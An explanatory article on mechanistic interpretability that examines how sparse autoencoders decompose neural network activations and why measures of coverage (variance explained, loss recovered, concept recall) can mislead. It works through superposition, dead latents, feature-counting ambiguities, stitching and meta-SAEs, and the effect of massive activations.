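# Coverage and sampling bias when many internal units of a neural network are probed at once

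## Recording every unit, and why that is not yet coverage

An artificial neural network turns an input into an output by passing it through layers of units. Each unit's value, called its activation, depends on the input and on the network's weights, which are the numbers set by training. Anyone who has the weights can run the network on any input and record every unit's activation. Interpretability researchers use these recordings to try to explain how networks arrive at their outputs. Much recent work in the field breaks the recordings into thousands or millions of learned parts, which a person can then examine and label.

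Even a complete recording of a network's units leaves two doubts. One is about coverage, meaning how much of what the network represents and computes those units account for. The other is about sampling bias. Researchers can't study every input or every unit, so their findings depend on which ones they choose, and a convenient choice may leave out something important.

### What a recording contains

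To make a recording, a researcher adds a few lines of code that copy a layer's values to storage as the network runs. A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and each layer produces a vector, or list of values, for each token. The recording is a table with a row for each token and a column for each unit. Because the code copies the values directly, there is no measurement noise. The researcher can also read the weights, and can overwrite any activation during a run to see how the output changes. Chris Olah's note *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* lists the ability to record all neurons, for arbitrarily many stimuli, first among the field's advantages over the study of brains.

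Neuroscientists cannot yet record every cortical neuron, according to Kaszás, Meszéna and colleagues (2025) in *Capturing the Electrical Activity of all Cortical Neurons*, who use a figure of roughly 92,000 neurons per cubic millimetre of mouse cortex. With two of the newest electrode probes, each with 1,536 channels, Chang, Dasgupta and colleagues (2026) recorded about 1,139 neurons per session in mice, as they report in *Neuropixels 1536 Channel Quad Base probe reveals brain-wide communication*. Meshulam, Angelaki and colleagues (2025), in *A brain-wide map of neural activity during complex behaviour*, obtained 75,708 well-isolated neurons by pooling 699 probe insertions in 139 mice, but these neurons were not all recorded at the same time. In all of these recordings, neurons that no electrode reached may have been driving the recorded ones.

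An artificial network has no such hidden cells, but a full recording of even a small one is enormous. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) studied a language model with a single layer of 512 neurons and collected that layer's activations at 8 billion points, or about four trillion numbers. Researchers still have to work out what each neuron's activations mean.

### Mixed neurons and superposition

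Going column by column to find out what makes each unit active often fails, because a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. In the image classifier Inception v1, one neuron responds to the faces of cats and the fronts of cars. Bricken and colleagues found a neuron in their small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are called polysemantic, and we learn little about what the network has detected from knowing that one is active.

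The plan was never reasonable for some layers. A transformer, the design behind current language models, carries information from layer to layer in a running sum called the residual stream. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) explains why the individual coordinates of such representations have no special standing: one could apply an arbitrary invertible linear transformation to the vectors and its inverse to the weights that follow, which would change every coordinate but leave the model's behavior the same. A direction in the space of activations, which is a weighted combination of units, might carry meaning instead. The common working assumption is that a network represents each feature, such as "this text is in French", along its own direction, and that an activation vector is the sum of the directions of the features present, each scaled by how strongly it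 is present.

If a network had no more features than units, the directions could all be perpendicular, and reading one feature would never pick up another. The superposition hypothesis holds that networks represent more features than they have dimensions, which forces some of the directions to overlap. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to compress five synthetic features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were usually present, the network represented only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it represented four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon.

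*Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses colours to show why it matters how rarely features occur together. Suppose two units represent three features, with red pointing along (1, 0), green along (−1/2, √3/2) and blue along (−1/2, −√3/2), at equal angles in a plane. A dark red, with red at 1/3 and no green or blue, lands on the point (1/3, 0). A salmon pink, with red at 1 and green and blue at 2/3 each, lands on the same point because the green and blue cancel most of the red. Reading both units therefore cannot distinguish dark red from salmon pink. But if at most two of the three features can be present together, the salmon pink cannot occur, and every point in the plane corresponds to exactly one mixture. The network can hold three features in two units provided that all three seldom occur at once.

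Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, give a smaller example in which a single unit stores two independent on-or-off features as opposite directions, so its value is the first minus the second. A readout that treats positive values as the first feature and negative values as the second fails only when both are on, because the unit's value is then zero, just as when both are off. If each feature is on 1% of the time, this readout accounts for about 99% of the variance of each. If each is on 30% of the time, it accounts for 57%. The best linear readout never accounts for more than half, however rare the features are.

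Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize" from their toy models to real networks. Finding polysemantic neurons does not settle the question, because neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that two features on perpendicular directions, which do not overlap, will both show up in both neurons if the directions sit at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. Bricken and colleagues describe a model with one on-or-off neuron, trained on data with four mutually exclusive features that each call for a different next token. The prediction loss is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for only one feature and about 0.7 if it fires for two, so ordinary training favours the mixed neuron.

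Trained language models provide more direct evidence of superposition, though not proof. Shi and colleagues recount that Gurnee and colleagues (2023) found early-layer neurons in the Pythia models that distinguish a particular compound word but also respond to unrelated word sequences. For one compound, the summed activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from everything else they observed. Gurnee and colleagues took this pattern as evidence of superposition, but did not try to show that the model had more features than neurons. Single neurons are therefore poor units to interpret, plausibly because of superposition, but the number of features is much harder to determine.

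### The sparse autoencoder

If a layer holds many features along overlapping directions, with only a few active at a time, the task is to find those directions from the activations alone. Mathematicians call this sparse dictionary learning. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates it with little enough compute to handle billions of data points. It is a small two-layer network, trained separately on activations recorded from the model under study.

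The SAE receives one activation vector x. Its first layer, the encoder, computes a score for each entry i of a large list, using a learned vector eᵢ and a learned offset bᵢ:

pᵢ = eᵢ · x + bᵢ

A nonlinear step then sets most of the scores to zero. In the original recipe this step is the ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero, so that zᵢ = max(0, pᵢ). A later variant, TopK, keeps only the k largest scores for each vector. The second layer, the decoder, tries to rebuild the input as a weighted sum of learned directions dᵢ, plus a constant c:

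x̂ = c + Σ zᵢdᵢ

Training adjusts all the learned numbers to reduce a loss with two terms:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ zᵢ

The first term is the reconstruction error, the squared distance between the activation and its rebuilt copy. The second term penalizes activity, with a weight λ that the researcher chooses, so that the SAE rebuilds each vector from few entries. The formula assumes every dᵢ has length one. Without a constraint like this, the SAE could reduce the penalty by shrinking the zᵢ and lengthening the dᵢ to match, without becoming any sparser. TopK needs no penalty, since k fixes the number of active entries directly.

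The set of directions dᵢ is the dictionary, and each entry, with its direction and its activation zᵢ, is a latent. Many papers call latents "features", but Shi and colleagues avoid that word because the method is supposed to establish whether a latent matches a feature of the model.

The three colours make a small test. Suppose an SAE has a perfect dictionary, with one latent for each colour pointing in exactly the right direction. Its encoder uses the same three directions, following the design in *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023). All offsets are zero and λ is 0.1.

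| Red, green, blue in the input | Activation x | Scores | Latents after ReLU | Rebuilt x̂ | Squared error | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8, 0, 0 | (0.80, 0) | 0.80, −0.40, −0.40 | 0.80, 0, 0 | (0.80, 0) | 0 | 0.08 |
| 1, 0.5, 0 | (0.75, 0.43) | 0.75, 0, −0.75 | 0.75, 0, 0 | (0.75, 0) | 0.19 | 0.26 |

With red alone, the ReLU removes the two negative scores, which were only interference, and the reconstruction is exact. In the second row the input also contains green at half strength, but the green latent stays at zero because the overlap with red cancels its score. TopK with k = 2 would give the same answer. Even a perfect dictionary can therefore miss a feature that is present. The correct amounts (1, 0.5, 0) would reduce the error to zero and the loss to 0.15, but this encoder cannot produce them. Different encoder weights would improve the result for this input but worsen it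 for others, because the formula that gives the exact amount of red when green is also present is wrong when blue is present instead.

A slower procedure that searched over combinations would find the green. Bricken and colleagues chose the weaker encoder partly because an elaborate search might recover things from the activations that the model, which also works with simple layers, cannot use. This reasoning is sensible but remains an assumption. Rajamanoharan and colleagues repeated it in 2024 but, as Shi and colleagues note, left open whether it holds empirically.

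In practice, nobody knows the directions in advance or how many to look for, so the size of the dictionary is a guess. Cunningham and colleagues set it as a multiple of the length of the activation vector. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 latents on the activations of 512 neurons. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial Anthropic model, with dictionaries of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million latents. In each dictionary, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token.

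Templeton and colleagues called a latent dead if it did not activate once over a sample of 10 million tokens. By that test, about 2% of latents were dead in the smallest dictionary, 35% in the middle one and 65% in the largest, which leaves roughly 12 million working latents out of 34 million. Better training can reduce the share of dead latents. According to Shi and colleagues, Gao and colleagues at one point saw 90% of latents die in very large dictionaries, then used a modified recipe to bring the share down to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million for GPT-4. Any such figure depends on the sample, because a latent for something that appears once in 100 million tokens would very probably look dead in a sample of 10 million.

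### Five selections

Researchers make five selections between the complete recording and a finished account of the network, and each can discard something the earlier ones kept.

1. The layers to record. Templeton and colleagues trained on the residual stream at one point, halfway through the model, partly because it was cheaper and partly because they expected abstract features there. Gemma Scope, an open collection of more than 400 SAEs that Shi and colleagues describe, covers every layer of two of Google's Gemma 2 models at three sites per layer, but only selected layers of the largest.

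2. The inputs to run. A unit has a value on every input, but a recording holds only the inputs that somebody ran. For one of their experiments Cunningham and colleagues trained dictionaries on the first 10,000 documents of the Pile, a large public collection of text, which gave about 7 million activations. An SAE has no occasion to learn a direction that its training text never calls up.

3. The latents that training produces. The size of the dictionary, the price of activity and the random starting point all affect which directions end up in it, and the loss rewards accurate rebuilding with few latents, whether or not those latents match anything the model uses.

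4. The latents and examples that a person inspects. Bricken and colleagues trained many dictionaries and concentrated their detailed analysis on the 4,096 latents of one run. For each latent they present, Templeton and colleagues show passages from the 20 texts that activate it most strongly, and they say that they picked their opening four for being straightforward to interpret.

5. The connections to infer. The weights link units to units, whereas an explanation in terms of latents needs links between latents, and those have to be estimated. One current method draws a graph of how the active latents influence one another on a single prompt. It holds fixed the model's attention patterns, which govern how information moves between tokens, and so, as Shi and colleagues observe, the graph leaves out how the model arrived at those patterns.

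## What coverage means and what it is a fraction of

Researchers usually quote a percentage to describe how much these selections lose. The field uses at least five different denominators for that percentage, and a high score against one implies little about the scores against the others.

| Kind of coverage | Amount covered | Denominator | Do we know the denominator? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layers and positions | Places in the network and the text that the researcher recorded | All layers, sites within layers, and token positions | Yes, exactly |
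| Variance | Variation in the activations that the dictionary rebuilds | Total variance of the activations on the chosen inputs | Yes, once the researcher fixes the inputs |
| Predictive behaviour | Performance that survives when rebuilt activations replace the real ones | Gap between the intact model and a deliberately damaged one | Yes, but it depends on the damage |
| Concepts | Listed concepts that have a matching latent | A list that somebody wrote | Yes for the list, no for everything the model represents |
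| Mechanisms | Computations that the explanation reproduces | All the computations the model performs | No |

Coverage of layers and positions can be measured by counting. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) trained dictionaries on one of the twelve layers of GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI language model. They used sequences of at most 128 tokens, although the model accepts up to 1,024. The training data therefore included no activations from the last seven eighths of the positions, and tests on equally short sequences would not reveal this gap.

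When coverage is measured by predictive behaviour, the researcher has to choose which baseline counts as 0% recovery. One convention replaces the layer's activations with zeros, and another replaces them with their average. Leask and colleagues report that their smallest dictionary recovers 91.5% of the model's performance against the zero baseline and 87.6% against the average baseline.

Concept coverage can be measured as a fraction of a known list of concepts. Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs in their largest dictionary, although Claude 3 Sonnet could name them all. Nobody has a similar list of everything the model represents, so its overall concept coverage can't be calculated this way. Coverage of mechanisms is even harder to measure, because a dictionary can reconstruct a layer's activations without showing how the model produced them or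 what later layers do with them.

In *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, Bushnaq warns against using predictive performance to stand in for the share of a model's features that a dictionary captures, which we can't measure. He argues that a dictionary might capture only half of the features, or a tenth, and still raise the prediction loss by a small fraction of a unit.

### Three hard cases

Reconstruction scores mean little without the number of active latents beside them. For example, a dictionary for GPT-2 Small can be built without any training. The residual stream has 768 coordinates, and because latents cannot be negative, each coordinate gets two latents, one for each direction, for a total of 1,536. This dictionary reconstructs every activation exactly, so it covers 100% of the variance and 100% of predictive behaviour, but it explains nothing because its latents are just the raw coordinates.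 The dictionary of the same size that Leask and colleagues trained recovers 94.2% of performance, relative to replacing the activations with zeros, but it uses about 40 latents per token instead of 768. Even together, the score and the number of active latents do not establish that the latents correspond to anything the model uses.

A dictionary can represent a concept without having a latent dedicated to it. Templeton and colleagues point out that a dictionary might represent New York City with one latent for "large non-capital city" and another for "in New York State", which identify the city only together. Counting only dedicated latents would miss the city, even though the reconstructed activation still carries the information and later layers could use it.

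We could also count combinations of latents, but then we would need a rule for which ones qualify. A dictionary of 1,000 latents contains 499,500 pairs, so it is hard to find a concept that no pair fits even roughly. We would also need to decide how exact the fit must be. For example, whether the New York pair also fits Buffalo depends on how large a city must be to count as large. Having a latent for a concept is different from carrying enough information to identify it, and a report of concept recall should specify which one it measures.

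Different numbers of latents can represent the same structure, so counting latents does not give a unique total. Leask and colleagues recount that Engels and colleagues (2024) found a group of GPT-2 latents whose activations trace a cycle across the days of the week. In an idealised version, the representations of the days are spread evenly around a circle of radius one in a plane. If two latents may be active at once, three latents spaced 120 degrees apart can rebuild every point exactly, and so can four latents along two perpendicular axes.

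If only one latent may be active, more latents give a better approximation. A point at angle δ from the nearest latent has a squared error of sin² δ. Averaging around the circle with m evenly spaced latents, the share of variance missed is

½ · (1 − sin(2π/m) / (2π/m))

Seven latents explain about 94% of the variance, fourteen about 98%, and twenty-eight about 99.6%. Rotating all the latents together by any angle gives another dictionary that is just as good. There is therefore no fixed number of weekday features here, so we can't say what fraction of them a dictionary has found.

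If the model used only seven separate points on the circle, one for each day, seven latents would be the natural choice. In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), Chris Olah suggests that if the model represented "midnight on Tuesday" as lying between Tuesday and Wednesday, that would be some evidence of a continuous feature. Each point on a continuous circle gives a direction with a fixed meaning, so counting each direction as a feature would give infinitely many features.

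### When "the fraction of features found" means something

These cases point to an argument, which is easier to examine one premise at a time:

1. The fraction of features found is the number of the model's features that a dictionary contains, divided by the number that the model has.
2. Counting the model's features requires a rule for what belongs on the list, and for when two entries are really one or one is really two.
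3. Different rules give different lists for the same model, and reconstructing the activations does not decide between them.
4. Unless some further fact about the model makes one list correct, the choice of rule is the researcher's, and the fraction can change with it.

The fraction therefore describes the model and its dictionary, rather than the researcher's conventions, only if the model has one correct list of features.

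Leask and colleagues support the third premise with an example in which each input shows one of three shapes in one of three colours. A dictionary could have six latents, one for each shape and colour, with two active per input. It could also have nine, one for each combination such as "blue square", with one active per input. Both dictionaries rebuild the inputs perfectly. A partial dictionary with only the three colour latents would cover half of the six-item list and none of the nine-item list.

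One could answer the fourth premise by agreeing on a list, as tests of concept recall do. This gives a well-defined fraction of the agreed list, which is often worth knowing, but it is not the fraction of the model's features. Weighting features by their contribution to the activations would avoid counting them, but that would again measure coverage of variance.

We would also need to know how long the correct list is. In the same Anthropic updates, Olah estimates this roughly from a dictionary with 13 million latents. The dictionary had entries for some of San Francisco's neighbourhoods, while Claude could answer questions about small coffee shops and street intersections there. He guesses that each neighbourhood has a hundred or more such places, and suggests that the model has at least a hundred times as many features as the dictionary. This assumes that each coffee shop has its own feature.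 If the model picks out a coffee shop by combining more general features, as in the New York City example, the missing part of the list could be much shorter.

### Stitching and meta-SAEs

Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if it is unique, complete and atomic, meaning that no unit can be broken down into smaller ones. To be well defined, the fraction of features found must have the size of a set with all three properties as its denominator. Leask and colleagues tested whether larger SAEs come closer to such a set, and concluded that increasing size alone is unlikely to produce one.

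"Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis" tests completeness with eight dictionaries for the same layer of GPT-2 Small, doubling in size from 768 latents to 98,304. The test, called SAE stitching, moves latents from a larger dictionary into a smaller one and measures the change in reconstruction error. If a latent carries something the smaller dictionary lacked, adding it should reduce the error, and the paper calls it novel. If a latent repeats what is already there, adding it should increase the error, because the rebuilt vector then contains the same content twice. The paper calls this a reconstruction latent, and it has to replace its counterparts in the smaller dictionary instead of joining them.

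Trying every combination would have taken far too much computation, so they sorted the latents by cosine similarity, which is 1 for two directions that coincide and 0 for two that are perpendicular. Adding latents with a similarity below 0.7 to everything in the smaller dictionary tended to reduce its error, so they used 0.7 as the cut-off. In the dictionary of 1,536 latents, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768, and adding them reduced the smaller dictionary's squared error by almost 10%. One of the 1,536 responds to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary have a similarity of only about 0.3. When it is active, the smaller dictionary's error rises by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the larger one.

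Leask and colleagues moved step by step from a dictionary of 768 latents to one of 12,288 by adding novel latents and then swapping groups of reconstruction latents. This is good evidence that the smaller dictionaries leave information out rather than just describing it more coarsely. The method cannot show that any dictionary is complete, because it always needs a larger one for comparison. The error was still falling at the largest sizes they tested, from 1.21 at 49,152 latents to 1.14 at 98,304.

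They repeated the stitching on two Gemma Scope dictionaries, of 16,384 and 32,768 latents, and could again move gradually from one to the other, but they had to lower the cut-off to 0.4. The number of "novel" latents depends on this cut-off, so it isn't a count of missing features.

One test of atomicity was to train a second SAE, called a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE was trained to reconstruct each direction from about four entries in a new dictionary of 2,304, called meta-latents. It split a latent for Albert Einstein into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words starting with a capital E. It split a latent for the Android operating system into meta-latents for mobile phones, operating systems and Californian cities.

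Leask and colleagues also checked a random sample of 1,000 latents. For each latent, they gave GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, descriptions of the active meta-latents and asked it to pick the latent's description from five options. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of an ordinary dictionary of similar size, so many entries in the large dictionary look like combinations of entries in a small one.

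It is less clear that the latents are only combinations. The meta-SAE explained only 55% of the variance of the directions, so the Einstein latent may contain something specific to Einstein. The four wrong answers in each quiz were random latents, which probably made the quiz easier. And even if we can write a direction as a sum of others, the model may not build it from them.

### Concepts that fill a curve or a surface

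Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, looked for manifolds (roughly, smooth curves or surfaces) like the weekday circle in Meta's language model Llama 3.1 8B. They wrote template sentences that varied one quantity at a time, such as temperature, age or colour, and recorded the activations at layer 19. The activations formed curved shapes with few dimensions, and similar values were close together. When they moved an activation gradually from the typical "Wednesday" position to the typical "Thursday" one, the probabilities of the model's next words also changed gradually. This is close to the evidence Olah had in mind, although it does not show how often the model produces the in-between positions on its own.

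An SAE captures a manifold, by their definition, if one small, fixed group of latents can reconstruct every point on it. The alternative is tiling, in which different latents cover different stretches of the manifold. They call this shattering when the tiles barely overlap, and dilution when many redundant latents overlap so that no small group suffices. On artificial data with 48 known shapes, capture worked best with about four latents active. Fewer led to shattering, and more led to dilution.

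Bhalla and colleagues compared five SAE designs in Llama, keeping only dictionaries that explained more than 85% of the variance. None achieved compact capture as they define it, and the overall pattern was dilution. For calendar years, most SAEs had some latents that tracked the last digit, activating every ten years, and others that tracked the decade. Such a dictionary may preserve all the information about the year, but a search for the "year" latent would fail, and a count of year-related latents would mostly reflect how finely the SAE had divided the curve. Bhalla and colleagues suggest that dictionaries from different training runs may disagree partly because they divide the same shape in different places.

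They chose concepts that vary continuously, so their results do not show how much of the model is organised this way. Counting manifolds instead of directions would not supply the missing denominator, because nobody has a list of manifolds either. They also searched for manifolds automatically, grouping latents by how they activate together, and found one they had not expected, for the degree of measurement uncertainty in scientific text. However, they regard this method as a workaround.

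### A test for atomic features

Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, instead assume that a model does have a correct list, work out what SAEs should then find, and check whether they find it. They assume that every representation is a sum of directions from a fixed list of M atoms, with at most K active on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that the sum determines how much of each atom is present.

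They prove that such a list is unique under certain conditions. Any other dictionary that meets the same standard of distinctness and reconstructs everything exactly needs at least K active latents, and it can have fewer than M latents in total only if some inputs need at least 2K active ones. The main condition is that every set of K atoms occurs together somewhere, in freely varying amounts. The colours and shapes fail this condition because no input is both red and green, so the theorem does not rule out the nine-latent dictionary.

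A weekday circle would also fail the condition if the position on the circle determines the amounts of all the atoms involved. Peng and colleagues argue that atoms with correlated activations can produce manifolds, and they recover the shapes for dates and colours from small sets of latents. They may well be right, but the theorem does not guarantee a unique set of atoms when the condition fails.

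Real dictionaries are probably much smaller than M. A further theorem, which they call the recovery principle, covers this case. If an SAE allows the right number of active latents, it should contain the most common atoms in its training data, and more of them as it grows. They derive three predictions:

- Many latents in a small dictionary should reappear in every larger one.
- Dictionaries trained on different texts should share latents.
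- Large enough dictionaries should contain both broad concepts and their narrower cases.

They tested these on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single vector, with dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 latents. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries had a match in all five larger ones. Dictionaries trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, compared with at most 15% for principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variance. On word prefixes, cities and biological species, the two largest sizes did best on average at every level, from broad to narrow.

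These predictions could have failed, so the results are evidence for atoms. But two directions count as a match at a similarity of 0.7, which means they can be about 45 degrees apart. That is much closer than chance in a space of thousands of dimensions, but far from identical. Peng and colleagues have also not yet tested the residual streams of language models, from which most of the dictionaries in this debate come.

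The results of Peng and colleagues are compatible with the stitching results of Leask and colleagues. Leask's group asked how much of a larger dictionary is absent from a smaller one, while Peng's group asked how much of a smaller dictionary survives in larger ones, and both amounts can be substantial. The groups differ over composite latents, which Peng's group calls molecules and expects to separate into atoms once a dictionary is large enough and allows enough active latents.

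Even if they are right, M remains unknown. The theorem also guarantees little. If an atom's frequency falls with the square of its rank, the number of atoms guaranteed to be recovered grows only with the square root of the dictionary's size, though SAEs recovered many more in simulations.

### A true list or a useful decomposition

The best reason to expect a true list is that some latents recur across dictionary sizes, training texts and even models. The largest dictionaries for the two embedding models shared about 11,000 latents with closely matching activations. Separate training runs would be unlikely to agree so often if the latents were only a researcher's convenience. Still, the shared latents make up only about 8% of each dictionary, and even if they are real, there may be no correct way to divide up the rest.

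Smith (2024), in *The 'Strong' Feature Hypothesis Could Be Wrong*, similarly argues that finding many features that correspond to single directions supports the claim that some do, but is not strong evidence that all do. In a later review of the post, Smith writes that "is wrong" would have been the better title. The review mainly argues against the idea that each direction stands for one concept a person can understand. If a model understands a concept by activating a feature for it, he asks, how does the feature understand the concept? This objection does not settle whether directions are the model's main internal format, which he treats as a separate claim.

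The alternative is to judge a dictionary by what we can do with it. Bricken and colleagues offered their detailed case studies as evidence that some units other than neurons are specific and causally active. Leask and colleagues recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task. When they used single latents to classify text on eight datasets, the best size varied by dataset. When they tried to remove one concept without disturbing others, larger dictionaries generally did worse.

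This approach fits the present evidence better, but it limits what a researcher can conclude. A researcher can show that a latent exists, and that changing it changes the model's output, without knowing the denominator. But failing to find a dangerous concept in a dictionary does not show that the model doesn't represent it unless the dictionary is a complete list, and no experiment described here has produced one.

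## Variance explained and loss recovered as measures of coverage

The fraction of a model's features that a dictionary contains may have no well-defined value, so researchers usually report something easier to measure. Variance explained measures how closely the dictionary reconstructs the activations, and loss recovered measures how well the model predicts text using the reconstructed activations. Either score can exceed 98% even when the dictionary misses a good deal.

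### Two scores and their baselines

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) compares the dictionary with a very crude guess, which predicts the average activation x̄ for every token:

FVU = average of ‖x − x̂‖² ÷ average of ‖x − x̄‖²

The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is 0 for a perfect reconstruction and 1 for one that does no better than always predicting the average. The variance explained is 1 − FVU.

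Loss recovered uses the model's predictions instead. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its loss is the average of the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. To score a dictionary, the researcher replaces one layer's activations with their reconstructions, lets the later layers run as usual, and records the new loss. Wiping out the layer altogether supplies the baseline:

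loss recovered = (L_wiped − L_rebuilt) ÷ (L_wiped − L_intact)

Suppose the intact model has a loss of 3.0 and the reconstructions raise it to 3.3. If wiping out the layer raises the loss from 3.0 to 5.0, the dictionary recovers 1.7 of that 2.0 increase, or 85%. If it raises the loss to 11.0 instead, the same dictionary recovers 7.7 of 8.0, or 96%.

Setting the residual stream to zero severely damages the model's predictions because it erases everything the earlier layers computed. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out that even a very poor explanation of the model's behaviour can score highly against this baseline. Their largest dictionary, with 16 million latents for GPT-4, recovers 98.2% of the loss by this measure.

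"Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders" prefers to measure the lost performance by how much compute it would take to train a model that predicts equally well. A language model's loss falls smoothly as its developer spends more compute on training. The developer can therefore find the amount of compute at which the loss equals L_rebuilt, the loss when the model runs on the dictionary's reconstructions, and divide it by the compute spent on the real model. For GPT-4 the result was 10%, equivalent to losing nine tenths of its training compute. The same dictionary seems to lose less than 2% of the model's performance when measured by loss recovered.

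The compute-equivalent score is more informative because it compares the damaged model with working language models. It is harder to obtain, because it requires a series of models trained in the same way with different amounts of compute, which outsiders rarely have. It also compares only average losses. A model trained with a tenth of the compute would probably make different mistakes from GPT-4 running on rebuilt activations, so we can't read the 10% as the share of GPT-4's knowledge that the dictionary captures.

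### One direction can hold most of the variance

Variance explained has a similar weakness, which comes from the activations themselves. In many language models, a few units take extremely large values, called massive activations, at a few token positions, often including the first. Early layers produce these values, which cause later layers to attend more to those tokens. Because variance depends on squared distances, a value a hundred times larger than usual contributes about ten thousand times as much.

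In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured the consequences in ten models: GPT-2, four sizes of Pythia, two each of Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2, and Qwen-2.5-7B. They recorded activations at the middle of each model on 5 million tokens of Wikipedia text, in passages of at most 128 tokens. They trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents and a dictionary four times as long as the activation vector. For most models they trained five dictionaries that differed only in the random seed, which set the starting weights and the order of the data.

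In these models, between about 70% and 99.9% of the variance lies along a single direction, the first principal component (PC1). We can work out how this affects the FVU by splitting every vector into its part along PC1 and the part perpendicular to it. The two parts are at right angles, so by Pythagoras their squared lengths add up. This holds for the reconstruction error and for the distance from the average:

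total error = E₁ + E⊥

total variance = V₁ + V⊥

Let w₁ = V₁ ÷ (V₁ + V⊥) be PC1's share of the variance. Dividing the total error by the total variance gives

FVU = w₁ · (E₁ ÷ V₁) + (1 − w₁) · (E⊥ ÷ V⊥)

The overall FVU is therefore a weighted average of the FVU along PC1 and the FVU everywhere else, which Delisle and Tan call the content FVU. Their SAEs rebuild PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero, and

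content FVU ≈ FVU ÷ (1 − w₁)

Delisle and Tan call 1 ÷ (1 − w₁) the dominance factor. On held-out text, PC1 held 96.85% of GPT-2's variance, which gives a factor of 1 ÷ 0.0315, or about 31.7. The dictionaries explained 99.56% of the variance, for an FVU of 0.0044. Multiplying this by 31.7 gives 0.14, so the dictionaries missed 14% of the variance outside PC1. Using a PC1 share of 97.0%, which Delisle and Tan also give for GPT-2, would raise the result to almost 15%. Because small changes in w₁ affect the result this much, w₁ should come from the same tokens as the FVU.

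In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first principal component (PC1) held 99.888% of the variance, so the total variance was about 890 times the variance outside PC1. The dictionaries explained 99.96% of the total variance but did not explain 33.0% of the variance outside PC1.

| Model | PC1's share of variance | Variance explained | Share missed outside PC1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 99.96% | 33.0% |
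| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 99.6% | 14.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 99.2% | 25.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 81.9% | 98.0% | 11.3% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 69.3% | 93.3% | 21.7% |

Variance explained, the usual score, can rank dictionaries in the wrong order. Qwen's dictionaries score highest on it and Gemma-2-9B's score lowest. When we leave out the first principal component (PC1), Gemma-2-9B's score higher than Llama's, and Qwen's score lowest.

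PC1 is part of the activations and the models depend on it, which is a reason to credit a dictionary for reconstructing it. When Delisle and Tan fixed PC1 at its average value, Qwen's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4 and GPT-2's from 3.9 to 4.7. But PC1 is a single number per token and carries little information about the text. Simple classifiers that sorted text by sentiment, topic or emotion averaged 80.0% accuracy on GPT-2's activations, both with and without PC1, and 38% on PC1 alone. GPT-2 seems to use PC1 mostly as a marker of position, since replacing it with its average for each token position left the loss almost unchanged.

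The effect also appears outside language models. In the image model DINOv2, PC1 held 96% of the variance, and dictionaries had an FVU of 1.3% overall but 34% on the remaining variance. The two FVUs were almost equal in a version of the model with registers, which are extra tokens where the massive activations can occur instead.

### Why the most important latents recur least

Researchers often rank latents by importance and examine the highest-ranked ones. Delisle and Tan measured a latent's importance as the rise in loss when they set it to zero in the reconstruction. They then checked whether dictionaries trained from other seeds contained a latent with a similar direction (cosine similarity of at least 0.7). One would expect important latents to recur more reliably than the rest, because the model and the data should constrain them more.

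The opposite held in the models that PC1 dominates. In GPT-2, 47 of the 50 most important latents had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 latents chosen at random. In Pythia-6.9B, 48 of the top 50 had no match. But in Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, where PC1 is weakest, 87% and 92% of the top 50 recurred.

An SAE can rebuild PC1 equally well in many ways. It could use one latent that points along PC1, or two that lean to opposite sides, so that their components perpendicular to PC1 cancel. For example, let v be the direction of PC1 and u any direction perpendicular to it, and suppose the two latents each point 80 degrees away from v, one towards u and the other away from u. To rebuild a vector of length a along v, each latent needs an activation of a ÷ (2 cos 80°), or about 2.9a.

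| Latents removed | What is left of the reconstruction | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | a along v | 0 |
| One | 0.5a along v and 2.84a along u | 8.3a² |
| Both | Nothing | a² |

Removing one latent does eight times as much damage as removing both, because nothing then cancels the other latent's component along u. The latent therefore looks very important. But the choice of u was arbitrary, and training with another seed will probably produce a different one. If the two directions are perpendicular, the latents from the two runs have a similarity of only about 0.03.

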